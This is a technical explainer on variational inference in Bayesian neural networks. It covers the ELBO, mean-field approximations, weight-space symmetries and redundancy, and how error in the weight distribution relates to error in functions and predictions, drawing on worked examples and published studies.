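# Variational inference in Bayesian neural networks: when the wrong distribution over weights still gives useful uncertainty

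## Weights, functions and predictions: what is being approximated

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and ordinary training chooses a single value for each. Many other settings of the weights would fit the training data about as well, but networks with those settings can disagree sharply on inputs unlike the training data. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) uses a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single setting, and it predicts by averaging the outputs of all the networks that the distribution covers. The averaged prediction is less confident on inputs where these networks disagree, because it spreads its probability over several answers.

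Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a network of useful size, so practitioners replace it with a simpler distribution. They usually choose this distribution by variational inference (VI), which turns the choice into an optimisation problem. The result is typically a poor approximation to the exact posterior, yet its predictions are sometimes good, sometimes better than those of the exact posterior, and sometimes useless. Explaining this requires distinguishing between approximating the distribution over weights, the distribution over functions, and the predictions.

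### The exact posterior and why it is out of reach

The Bayesian calculation starts with a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses which weight settings w are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior:

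p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

For a new input x*, the prediction is the average of the individual networks' predictions, weighted by the posterior:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) p(w | D) dw

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell et al., 2015) likens the posterior predictive, or Bayesian model average, to an ensemble of uncountably many networks.

The numerator in Bayes' rule is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, because the prior is a formula and the likelihood takes one pass over the training data. The denominator p(D), called the evidence, is hard to compute because it is the integral of the numerator over every possible setting. This integral has as many dimensions as the network has weights, and the non-linear layers rule out a closed-form answer. Evaluating it on a grid is impractical even for a small network, since ten values per weight would require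 10^100 evaluations for a hundred weights.

Sampling methods such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoid computing the evidence because they need only the numerator of Bayes' rule. They were long confined to small problems. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that this has changed, and collect results in which sampling matches or beats optimisation-based methods on image classifiers of up to 73 million parameters. They concede that no one can guarantee, with a realistic amount of computation, that a sampler has converged in so many dimensions. The samples used as a reference for judging variational methods are therefore also an approximation, though a much more flexible one.

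### Variational inference

VI fixes a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member q(w) closest to the posterior. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p(· | D)) = E_q [ log q(w) − log p(w | D) ]

Here E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments matters a great deal. Because the average is over q, a region where q puts no probability contributes nothing, however much of the posterior lies there. Putting probability where the posterior has almost none increases the divergence sharply. A variational solution can therefore miss most of the posterior and still have a modest divergence, and it tends to be too narrow rather than too wide.

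The formula still contains the posterior, which nobody has. Expanding log p(w | D) by Bayes' rule isolates the unknown part, because log p(D) does not depend on w. Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues (2022), in *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference*, write the result as an identity, which rearranges to

log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p(· | D))

where

ELBO(q) = E_q [ log p(D | w) ] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

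The evidence lower bound (ELBO) equals the log evidence minus the KL divergence from q to the posterior. The divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log evidence. Because the log evidence is the same for every q, raising the ELBO by one nat lowers the divergence by one nat. Maximising the ELBO therefore minimises the divergence without computing it. But the divergence remains unknown, so an ELBO of −500 could come from a perfect approximation to the posterior of a model with log evidence −500, or from a terrible approximation to the posterior of a model with higher log evidence.

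The ELBO has two terms. The first is higher for weight distributions under which the training data are probable, and the second is a penalty for any departure from the prior.

The mean-field approximation makes every weight independent of the others, and for neural networks it nearly always means a Gaussian with one mean and one variance per weight. This doubles the number of parameters. By contrast, a Gaussian with all correlations between a million weights would need about 500 billion covariance entries. The statisticians' review *Variational Inference* (2016) points out that a mean-field family can capture any distribution of a single variable. It cannot express a dependence between variables, such as "if this weight is larger, that one must be smaller", and the posterior of a neural network has many such dependencies.

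### From description length to Bayes by Backprop

The idea dates from 1993 and began with compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who conveys the training labels to a receiver by transmitting a network's weights and then its errors. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. An imprecise weight takes fewer bits, so they gave each weight Gaussian noise with its own mean and variance. The expected message length for such a weight is the KL divergence between its distribution and a prior that sender and receiver have agreed on. Adding this length to the data misfit gives the negative ELBO, up to constants. Hinton and van Camp knew this was an approximation, and described the full Bayesian calculation as "correct, but intractable".

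In Hinton and van Camp's one experiment, the solution with the best value of the objective made poor predictions. The task was to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 105 training cases, with a network of 521 weights. On a scale where 1.0 is the squared error from always guessing the mean, the network scored 0.967 without noise or penalty, 0.317 with ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.286 with the new method. But the objective was lowest when the network ignored its input and guessed the mean. Hinton and van Camp reached the useful solution only by gradually raising the new method's penalty on the weights from 5 per cent to full strength. They called the episode "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of applying it.

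Researchers also disagreed from the start about whether to treat the weights as independent. In 1992, David MacKay wrote that diagonal approximations, which leave out correlations between weights, were "no good because of the strong posterior correlations" (quoted in Farquhar, Smith and Gal, 2020, *Liberty or Depth*). Hinton and van Camp replied that MacKay had measured correlations around a network found by ordinary training. They argued that training the independent Gaussians directly might lead to a part of weight space where assuming independence does little harm, but they did not know whether this effect was strong enough.

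Their exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer. The algorithm that made the approach general, and that most later work takes as its baseline, is Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015. Each weight has a mean μ and a second parameter ρ, which sets the standard deviation through σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), a formula that keeps σ positive. One training step goes as follows:

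1. Draw a standard normal random number ε for every weight.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights on the training data and compute log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w), a one-sample estimate of the negative ELBO.
4. Compute the gradients with respect to μ and ρ and move both a little way downhill.

The second step is the important one because all the randomness sits in ε, which does not depend on μ or ρ, so the gradient can pass through the sampled weights to both parameters. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to w, and the algorithm only has to scale and shift it. When training uses M small batches of data, the simplest scheme assigns 1/M of the KL term to each batch.

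On handwritten digits, Blundell and colleagues obtained accuracy comparable to dropout, a regularisation method that switches off random units during training. Larger networks were harder to train. A single sample of the weights gives a noisy gradient, and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reports that the plain algorithm needs several times as many passes over the data and that its loss diverges on large models. A refinement called Flipout helps by giving each example in a batch its own perturbation. A variational network can therefore give bad results either because optimisation failed or because no good mean-field solution exists.

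### Three levels of comparison

An approximation q can be compared with the exact posterior at three levels.

The first is the weights: does q(w) resemble p(w | D)? This is the comparison that the ELBO makes.

The second is the distribution over functions. Each setting of the weights determines a function from inputs to outputs, so any distribution over weights induces a distribution over functions. The weight posterior induces the function posterior. Different weight settings can produce the same function, for example when two hidden units swap places, and the function posterior adds up their probability.

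The third is the prediction at a single input, the averaged output that a user sees. It contains less information than the function posterior. Suppose one distribution puts half its probability on a function that answers "yes" at two inputs and half on a function that answers "no" at both, while another makes the two answers independent, each with a 50 per cent chance of "yes". Both distributions give the same prediction at either input alone, and they differ only on questions that involve both inputs.

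An exact formula links the first two levels. The KL divergence obeys a chain rule, which *Divide and Couple* (2019) states for any pair of random variables: the divergence between two joint distributions is the divergence for one variable plus the expected divergence for the other given the first. Take the weights w and the function f as the pair. Since w determines f, adding f to the description changes nothing, and so

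KL over weights = KL over functions + E_q(f) [ KL( q(w | f) ‖ p(w | f, D) ) ]

The last term measures how differently q and the exact posterior spread probability over the weight settings that compute the same function, averaged over the functions that q produces. No prediction depends on this term, because weight settings that compute the same function give the same output for every input.

A model with a single weight shows how the formula works. Let the output be w²x, and let the posterior consist of two equal, narrow peaks at w = 2 and w = −2. A Gaussian that matches the first peak and ignores the second has twice the posterior's density there, so its weight error is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Both peaks produce the same functions, so the function error is zero and the last term accounts for the whole 0.69. Now let the output be wx, with a single Gaussian peak as the posterior, and let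 q have the right width but sit 1.18 standard deviations too high. The weight error is again 0.69 nats, but every weight gives a different function, so all of it is function error. VI minimises the weight error, which is the same for both approximations, even though only the second biases the predictions.

Since the last term cannot be negative, the function error is never larger than the weight error. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, derive the inequality for distributions that share a network architecture from the data processing inequality, a general result that passing two random variables through the same transformation cannot make them easier to tell apart. They add that the two errors are equal when each weight setting yields its own function. The same reasoning carries over to the third level:

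KL of one prediction ≤ KL over functions ≤ KL over weights

So a small weight error guarantees a small function error and accurate predictions. By Pinsker's inequality, a weight error of 0.02 nats means that no class probability can be off by more than 0.1. When the weight error is large, as it is in practice, the functions and predictions may or may not be accurate. If the weights were independent under both distributions, their errors would add up, so 0.001 nats per weight in a network of a million weights would come to 1,000 nats, which is too large for the bound to impose any limit. Whether the functions are right then has to be checked case by case.

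VI minimises the sum of the two terms, not the function error alone. Within a restricted family, the q with the smallest sum may therefore have a larger function error than another member, if its harmless term is small enough to compensate. So a wrong weight distribution that is harmless in itself can still lead training to worse functions.

### Why functions, and not weights

Many researchers now see the weight posterior as only a means to an end. Farquhar and colleagues write that one "does not care about the posterior distribution over the weights" for its own sake, because accuracy, log-likelihood and most decision procedures depend on the weights only through the predictive distribution. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, call the distribution over functions "the primary object of interest in most settings".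 They also argue that a prior over weights is a poor way to express what people know about a problem, since that knowledge concerns how outputs should behave, not what values individual weights should take. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, make the same complaint about ordinary training, where most penalties apply to the parameters although the goal is to find a function. Some of this work fits the distribution over functions directly.

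Sampling experiments offer some support. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) compared separate HMC runs. The runs differed on enough individual weights to show that they were exploring different parts of weight space, but their predictions agreed on most test inputs. The researchers would have judged the runs a failure if they had looked only at the weights.

I would not push the argument all the way, though.

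The argument has limits, and both Farquhar and colleagues and Rudner, Chen and colleagues qualify it with the word "most". In continual learning, for instance, the weight posterior from one dataset can serve as the prior for the next, so an error in it that did not show in predictions on the first dataset may matter on the second. Sommer and Rügamer also warn that checks on functions can favour samplers that produce misleadingly similar networks, though they accept that checks on individual weights reveal little about a BNN.

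### Scoring the predictions

At the third level, predictions are usually judged against the true labels. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and describes two scores that recur in this literature. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, here averaged over the test cases. Lower is better for both.

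Suppose three models give the same answers to 200 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 80 of the first 100 right and 60 of the second 100. They differ only in the confidence they assign to those answers.

| | Confidence, first 100 | Confidence, second 100 | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.609 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.587 |
| Model C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.611 |

Model A is overconfident by 0.1 on half the questions, so its ECE is 0.05. Model B's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups. Model C also has a perfect ECE, because it gives every question 70% confidence and answers 140 out of 200 correctly. ECE therefore ranks C above A, even though C doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones and has a slightly worse NLL. NLL is more demanding because only the true probabilities minimise it in expectation, but it mixes calibration with the ability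 to tell easy cases from hard ones. A claim that a variational network has "good uncertainty" may be based on either score.

A network can also be well calibrated without a distribution over weights. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's raw outputs by a single constant, chosen on held-out data, and leaves its accuracy unchanged. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) treats it as a baseline, partly because differences in overall confidence can hide other differences between models. A BNN that beats an unscaled network on ECE may have improved calibration no more than temperature scaling would have.

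Both scores compare predictions with observed outcomes, not q with the exact posterior, which can itself predict badly if the prior or the likelihood is wrong. Burt and colleagues warn that poor inference in a poor model can produce good test results, so they propose testing inference methods on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known and the approximation error can be measured separately from the quality of the predictions. Deep networks have no closed-form posterior, and the nearest substitute is a long, computationally demanding HMC run.

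## Hidden units that can be swapped: missing most of the weight posterior at no cost

The model with output w²x had two posterior peaks that gave the same functions. An approximation that covered one peak therefore had a weight error of log 2 and no function error. Neural networks have the same kind of duplication on a vastly larger scale. Consider a network with one hidden layer of M units and a single output:

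f(x) = v₁ φ(u₁·x + b₁) + … + v_M φ(u_M·x + b_M)

Unit m has incoming weights u_m, a bias b_m and an outgoing weight v_m, and φ is the non-linear activation function. Several changes to the weights and biases leave f(x) the same at every input.

### The symmetries, and which of them survive the prior

Swapping two hidden units along with all their weights only reorders the terms of the sum. This permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, and M units have M! orderings.

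Tanh is an odd function, so tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight therefore leaves the network's output unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. Each unit can be flipped independently, so M hidden units give 2^M equivalent combinations of signs.

The ReLU activation, max(0, z), is not odd, but multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weight by c therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. Because c can vary continuously, every setting of the weights belongs to an infinite family that gives the same function. If the hidden units are linear and have no biases, the function depends only on products of the two layers' weights, so applying the same rotation to both layers also leaves it unchanged.

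A change to the weights that preserves the function also preserves the likelihood, but the posterior depends on the prior too. If the prior is an independent Gaussian with the same variance τ² for every weight, its density depends only on the sum of the squared weights. Permutations, sign flips and rotations leave this sum unchanged, so they also leave the posterior density unchanged. Rescaling changes the sum. A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 computes the same function as a unit with both weights equal to 1, but the sums of squares are 4.25 and 2. With τ = 1, the second unit's weights have about three times the prior density. A prior with different variances for different units would also break the permutation symmetry.

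A Gaussian prior breaks the rescaling symmetry but does not remove its effects. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that the best weight setting under this prior is always balanced, so rescaling produces no further optima. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, checked whether training reaches that balance. They trained networks of 392 parameters on handwritten digits with weight decay, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior, then computed the rescaling that minimizes the sum of squared weights. None of the trained networks had reached that minimum.

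The posterior itself is balanced only on average, so a single draw can lie some way from the balanced point. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for ReLU units without biases, the expected squared size of a unit's incoming weights exceeds that of its outgoing weights by exactly τ² times the difference in their number. For five incoming weights and one outgoing weight, the excess is 4τ².

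### One copy out of 2^M·M!

In a tanh network with M hidden units, permuting the units and flipping their signs gives K = 2^M·M! equivalent copies of every solution. For 128 units, Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) report 1.31 × 10^254 copies in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry*.

Suppose that the copies are well separated, so that the posterior p is an equal mixture of K distributions p₁, …, p_K that do not overlap. Let the approximation q match p₁ perfectly and ignore the rest. Wherever q has any probability, the posterior density is p₁/K, and so

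KL(q ‖ p) = E_q [ log p₁ − log(p₁/K) ] = log K = M log 2 + log M!

For M = 50 this comes to 34.7 + 148.5, or about 183 nats, so the approximation covers one part in 3 × 10^79 of the posterior's probability.

As in the w²x model, the function error is zero because every copy induces the same distribution over functions, so all 183 nats are harmless. Wiese and colleagues prove that, under a prior that respects the symmetries, integrating over one representative region and multiplying by K gives the full posterior predictive, apart from a negligible set of weights that some symmetry leaves unchanged.

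The error is also harmless during training. For any q that stays within the region of p₁, whether or not it fits p₁ well,

ELBO(q) = log p(D) − log K − KL(q ‖ p₁)

Log K does not depend on q, so the best q is the same as it would be if the other copies did not exist.

The constant does matter when someone uses the ELBO to choose a network's width. Even a perfect fit to one copy understates the log evidence by 22 nats for 10 tanh units and by 183 nats for 50, so the comparison is biased towards the narrower network by 161 nats unless the user adds log K back.

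### When the copies overlap

Without the assumption of separate copies, the divergence has an extra term:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p₁) + log K − E_q [ log( (p₁ + … + p_K) / p₁ ) ]

The extra term is zero when no other copy has density where q lies. When copies overlap, the term is positive and grows as q moves from the centre of p₁ towards another copy. Moving q into the region between copies can therefore raise the ELBO even though the networks there fit the data worse.

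A network with two tanh units can compute tanh(x) − tanh(3x) if the first unit has incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 1, and the second has 3 and −1. Swapping the two units' weights gives the same function. Halfway between these two settings, both units have incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 0, so the network outputs zero everywhere. A Gaussian centred there would represent neither correct solution.

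*Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) proves that equivalent modes lie close to one another in wide networks with one hidden layer, and argues that single-peaked approximations then interpolate between them and underfit. Intuitively, a wide layer is likely to contain two units with nearly the same weights, and swapping them barely changes the weight vector. So the calculation for M = 50 is exact only if all the units are clearly distinct and the data determine their weights tightly. Few practical networks meet that condition, and redundant weights can substantially worsen a variational fit even in a linear model.

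### Splitting one unit into several

Networks usually have more hidden units than the function they are learning requires, which adds another symmetry. Rügamer studies this symmetry in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, no biases and a Gaussian prior. The true function needs M* units, and the model has M.

If M = M*, the posterior shrinks onto M! points as the data grow. These points all give the true function, so the variance of the predictions goes to zero. The variance of the weights does not, because a given hidden unit could match any of the M true units. Rügamer shows that the remaining total variance is the sum of the squared distances between each true unit's weights and their average, so it depends only on how much the true units differ from one another. In simulations with five true units and between 64 and 16,384 observations, the predictions converged to the true function while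 the total weight variance stayed constant. Within a single labelling of the units, the weight variance also vanished.

If M is larger than M*, several units can together compute the same function as one. Suppose a true unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1. Two units can replace it, one with both weights equal to 0.8 and the other with both equal to 0.6. For positive inputs, their outputs are 0.64x and 0.36x, which add up to x. The squared weights add up to 2 in both cases, so the Gaussian prior density is also the same.

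In general, k units can replace the original unit if each has all of the original's weights multiplied by √c, where c is that unit's share and the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. Rügamer proves that optimal weights can differ only in this way, apart from permutations and idle units, provided that no two true units have incoming weights along the same line. A single surplus unit turns isolated optimal points into continuous curves. Curves for different allocations of units meet where some unit's share falls to zero, so the optima no longer form K separate peaks.

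More data cannot determine the shares, because every split gives the same likelihood. Kobialka and colleagues show that the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for proportions that add up to one. Its density is proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power α − 1, with α = (p + 1)/2 for a network with p inputs. α depends on p because the weight settings that surround a unit with share c occupy a volume proportional to c^(p/2), which favors splits in which every unit has a substantial share. Without this factor, α would be 1/2 and lopsided splits would be the most common. With five inputs and two units sharing one role, α is 3, and each share averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.19, even with unlimited data.

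The derivation uses a thin tube of uniform width around the set of splits. Real data may constrain the weights more tightly at some splits than at others, so the law should be tested empirically. Rügamer drew posterior samples from networks with up to 40 units, assigned each unit to the true unit it most resembled, and found that the shares closely followed the predicted distribution for groups of 2 to 14 units.

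### Is the leftover uncertainty real?

Researchers usually divide predictive uncertainty into an aleatoric part, due to noise in the data, and an epistemic part, due to lack of knowledge. They measure the epistemic part by how much predictions vary between networks drawn from the posterior, and expect it to vanish with enough data. Rügamer argues that this measure omits real uncertainty, since the weights stay uncertain even after the function is known, and proposes a broader measure that also counts the total variance of the weights.

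The argument is weak for someone who only wants predictions. When M = M*, the leftover variance concerns which unit has which label, and the labels don't affect predictions. Rügamer accepts that working with functions instead of weights largely removes the problem.

The argument is stronger for procedures that use the weights directly. Rügamer tested elastic weight consolidation, which trains a network on a second task while penalising changes to weights that were important for the first. In a network with 20 units where 5 would do, the usual estimate of the importance of groups of redundant units was about seven times too high, and correcting it lowered the error on the second task by about 0.125. However, Rügamer reports only the second task's error, which a weaker penalty would tend to reduce anyway, so the effect on the first task is unknown.

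Redundancy also distorts the standard test of whether a sampler has converged, because the test compares individual weights across separate runs. Rügamer's corrected version, which discounts the variance due to splitting, measured convergence more accurately.

### Weights that keep their prior spread

Kobialka and colleagues go further and argue that in a very redundant network most individual weights have nearly the same distribution after training as before it. Their simplest example is a linear network that computes Σ w₁ₘw₂ₘx, where the data fix the sum of the products at a slope β. As the number of hidden units M grows, the posterior variance of each weight approaches the prior variance τ², and the covariance between a unit's two weights is β/M. With M = 100, β = 1 and τ = 1, the data barely change the distribution of any single weight, and each pair has a correlation of about 0.01. Those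 hundred small covariances add up to the slope, so they contain everything the network has learned. An approximation with the correct mean and variance for every weight, but no correlations, would have an expected slope of zero.

A similar argument applies locally to larger networks. Near a well-fitted solution, some directions in weight space leave the outputs on the training inputs unchanged, at least to first order. The likelihood is flat in those directions, so the posterior variance equals the prior variance. A network with 10,000 weights and a single output, trained on 1,000 examples, has at least 9,000 such directions. Some of them are not symmetries, because they change the outputs at other inputs. The spread along these directions contributes to the uncertainty that a Bayesian network should report on unfamiliar inputs, and an approximation that omits this spread can produce overconfident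 predictions.

This result seems to conflict with the Dirichlet law, under which the weights of each duplicate shrink as the layer widens. But Kobialka and colleagues stress that the law applies only near the solutions with the smallest weights. Random fluctuations around those solutions can restore a spread like that of the prior.

### Sampling real posteriors

Researchers can remove the symmetries from posterior samples in small networks. Wiese and colleagues did this for a network with three tanh units, which has 48 equivalent copies of every solution. They drew samples from many independent runs of the sampler and mapped equivalent samples onto one another. On one synthetic dataset a single peak remained, so covering one copy would have captured everything. On another, three peaks remained, each corresponding to a different function that fitted the data.

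If the three functions were equally probable and all the peaks were separate, an approximation that covered one peak of the posterior for the second dataset would have a weight error of log 144, or about 4.97 nats. Of this, log 48 (3.87 nats) would come from the missing copies and would not affect the predictions. The remaining log 3 (1.10 nats) would be function error, because the predictions would leave out two of the three functions.

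The number of samples needed for accurate predictions therefore depends on the number of different functions, not the number of copies. Wiese and colleagues assumed three functional modes that a chain reaches with probabilities 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, and derived that 1,274 chains are enough to visit all of them with 99 per cent probability. This bound is very loose, because the chance that n independent chains all miss the rarest mode is 0.92^n, which drops below 1 per cent at 56 chains. In a network with three layers of 16 tanh units, which has about 2.6 × 10^54 copies of each solution, their predictive distribution had settled by 1,274 samples.

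They also compared one sample from each of many chains with the same number of samples from one long chain, scoring both by average test log-likelihood (the negative NLL, so higher is better). On concrete strength data, the larger network scored 0.26 with many chains and 0.25 with one. On yacht resistance data, the scores were 3.31 and 0.15. Missing copies of the same function cannot cause a gap like that, so the single chain must have missed important functions or failed to converge.

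Sampling chains rarely move between copies. Rügamer tracked the order of the units along each chain and found that it changed less than once per chain on average. The samplers used as the reference for variational methods therefore also miss nearly all of the weight posterior.

Laurent and colleagues examined larger networks, including ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). For each task they trained 1,000 networks from separate random starts and treated the collection as the reference posterior. They measured the distance between these weights and 100 samples from each approximate method, before and after removing permutations and rescalings. Because the reference comes from ordinary training, it may differ from the Bayesian posterior. The networks in a deep ensemble are trained in the same way as the reference, so the ensemble's distance is zero by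 construction.

On CIFAR-100, a single mean-field approximation had a distance of 9.0, an accuracy of 57.6 per cent and an ECE of 0.218. A mixture of ten such approximations, trained separately, had a distance of 6.1, an accuracy of 66.3 per cent and an ECE of 0.013. Averaging relabelled copies of one approximation would not have changed the predictions, so the gain must have come from different functions. The mixture still had the smaller distance after symmetry removal, at 5.6 against 10.2 for the single approximation. These networks are a weak test of the standard objective, though, because Laurent and colleagues multiplied the KL term by only 2 × 10⁻⁹.

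*On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) reports that, after a suitable permutation of hidden units, a straight path in weight space with only a low barrier can join two separately trained variational solutions. The two solutions may still compute different functions, so they may differ by more than relabelling.

Closeness in weight space was a poor guide to accuracy in the same study. On TinyImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, Laurent and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a Gaussian to a trained network. The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the loss at the solution, and SWAG uses the weights that training visits near it. A mixture of ten Laplace approximations was closer to the reference than a mixture of ten SWAG approximations, before and after symmetry removal. But the Laplace mixture classified 34.4 per cent of images correctly,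 against 64.8 per cent for the SWAG mixture.

Kobialka and colleagues drew many more samples, up to 10 million from 10,000 chains, for networks with four hidden layers of 16 units. Plots of pairs of weights showed distinct, symmetric patterns in the three-unit network of Wiese and colleagues, but these merged into smooth distributions in the larger networks. Weights in the middle layers were distributed much like the prior, while those in the first and last layers often were not, and strong correlations between weights remained. The test log-likelihood rose steeply over the first 10 to 20 chains and only slowly after that, although the units in a network of this shape can be reordered in about 2 × 10^53 ways.

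Kobialka and colleagues trained a residual network with about 76,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Mean-field VI reached an accuracy of 71.3 per cent and an average test log-likelihood of −0.84. Sampling with ten chains reached 82.7 per cent and −0.51 in slightly less time. Ten chains also leave out almost every copy, so missing copies cannot account for the difference. It may instead come from the noisy gradients that Kobialka and colleagues mention, the functions that a single Gaussian leaves out, or a poor fit within the one region that it covers.

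## Redundant weights in a linear model: how the objective picks the wrong approximation

Covering only one of many separate copies of the posterior lowers the ELBO by a fixed number of nats, so it does not change which approximation scores highest. Redundancy can also be continuous, when the weights can move along whole directions without changing the fit. Kurle and colleagues study this case in a linear regression simple enough to solve by hand. There, the distribution with the highest ELBO has the wrong predictive variance, although the same mean-field family contains a distribution whose predictions are exact.

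### The exact posterior

The model has K weights, and its output is their average plus noise:

y = (w₁ + … + w_K) / K + ε

The noise ε is Gaussian with variance σy². Every observation has the same input, a vector of ones, so the function is a single number f, the average of the weights. Each of the K weights has an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance Kσ0². The factor K keeps the prior variance of f at σ0², so extra weights add redundancy without changing the prior over functions.

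After N observations with mean ȳ, the precision of f (the reciprocal of its variance) is the sum of the prior's precision and the data's:

1 / Var(f) = 1/σ0² + N/σy²

With N = 10, σ0² = 1 and σy² = 0.1, the exact posterior of f has precision 1 + 100 = 101, so its variance is 0.0099 and its mean is 0.990ȳ for any K.

The posterior over the weights is also Gaussian. Its precision matrix has 1/(Kσ0²) + N/(K²σy²) on the diagonal and N/(K²σy²) everywhere else, which for K = 10 means 1.1 and 1. Inverting the matrix gives each weight a variance of 9.01, a little below the prior's 10, and a covariance of −0.99 with every other weight. The data barely constrain any single weight, but they constrain the sum much more tightly. The negative covariances reduce the sum's variance to 0.99, from the 90.1 it would have if the weights were independent with the same variances.

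### The mean-field optimum

A mean-field Gaussian cannot represent these covariances. The KL divergence from a mean-field Gaussian to a Gaussian posterior is smallest when each mean equals the exact posterior mean and each variance is the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of the posterior precision matrix. That reciprocal, here 1/1.1 or about 0.909, is the variance a weight would have if the other nine were fixed.

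The approximate weights are thus about ten times less variable than the exact ones. Their average is about nine times more variable, because ten independent errors of variance 0.909 give the average a variance of 0.0909, against the correct 0.0099. In general the optimum gives

1 / Var(f) = 1/σ0² + (N/K)/σy²

This is the exact formula with N/K observations in place of N. Only the variance is affected, since the mean still uses all the data. VI is usually said to be too narrow, which is true for these weights, but for the function it is too wide.

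A second mean-field distribution, with the same means but a variance of 0.099 for every weight, gives the average the correct variance of 0.0099. However, its KL divergence from the weight posterior is 16.3 nats, compared with 9.7 for the mean-field optimum, so its ELBO is 6.6 nats lower.

The chain rule for the KL divergence explains the difference. Of the optimum's 9.68 nats, 2.98 are function error and 6.70 are harmless because they don't affect predictions. The second distribution has no function error and 16.31 harmless nats. For K = 10, the posterior is narrow along the sum (variance 0.099) and wide in the other nine directions (variance 10). A mean-field Gaussian with equal variances has the same width in every direction, so one that is narrow enough along the sum is far too narrow in the other nine. The ELBO counts the error in all ten directions, although predictions depend only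 on the sum.

Adding weights makes the imbalance worse:

| K | Weight variance, exact | Weight variance, mean-field optimum | Function variance, mean-field optimum (exact: 0.0099) | Function error (nats) | Harmless error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.01 | 0.909 | 0.0909 | 2.98 | 6.70 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 50.0 | 0.500 | 22.79 | 9.56 |
| 1,000 | 999.0 | 909.1 | 0.909 | 43.15 | 2.20 |

At K = 1,000, each weight's variance is within 10 per cent of the correct value, but the function variance is 92 times too large and close to the prior's. Someone who checked only individual weights would conclude that the approximation improves with K.

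Two formulas in the paper need correcting. Kurle and colleagues describe the optimum as the prior multiplied by a Gaussian approximation to the likelihood. Their equation 19 gives this Gaussian factor the right variance but centres it on ȳ, so the product has a mean of 0.909ȳ at K = 10 and 0.091ȳ at K = 1,000. The true optimum has a mean of 0.990ȳ for every K. At K = 10, the factor should be centred on 1.089ȳ. The correction affects the paper's conclusion that the approximation collapses to the prior as K grows, because only the variance does so.

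### The invariance gap

Adding any vector whose entries sum to zero to the weights leaves their average unchanged. Kurle and colleagues call this translation invariance, and it covers K − 1 of the K directions. To measure its effect, they start from a mean-field distribution q₀, which is the prior times a simple likelihood factor. They then average that factor over all such translations and multiply the result by the prior to get q_mix. The two distributions make the same predictions, but q_mix has the correlations that q₀ lacks. With the right parameters, q_mix is the exact posterior, and the corresponding q₀ is the second distribution above, with weight variance 0.099.

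Since the predictions agree, the expected log-likelihoods agree too, and the two ELBOs differ only in the KL term:

ELBO(q₀) = ELBO(q_mix) − KL(q₀ ‖ q_mix)

The last term is the invariance gap. Equation 10 of the paper gives the ELBO difference the wrong sign, which would make q₀ the better of the two. The proof in the appendix and the discussion around the equation both match the version here.

In the linear model the gap equals the harmless error in the table, and it has a simple form:

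gap = (K − 1)/2 · (ln φ + 1/φ − 1)

Here φ is the prior variance of a weight divided by its variance under q₀. The gap is zero when the two variances are equal (φ = 1) and grows as the variance under q₀ shrinks. At K = 10, the gap is 6.70 nats for the mean-field optimum (φ = 11) and 16.31 nats for the distribution with exact predictions (φ = 101).

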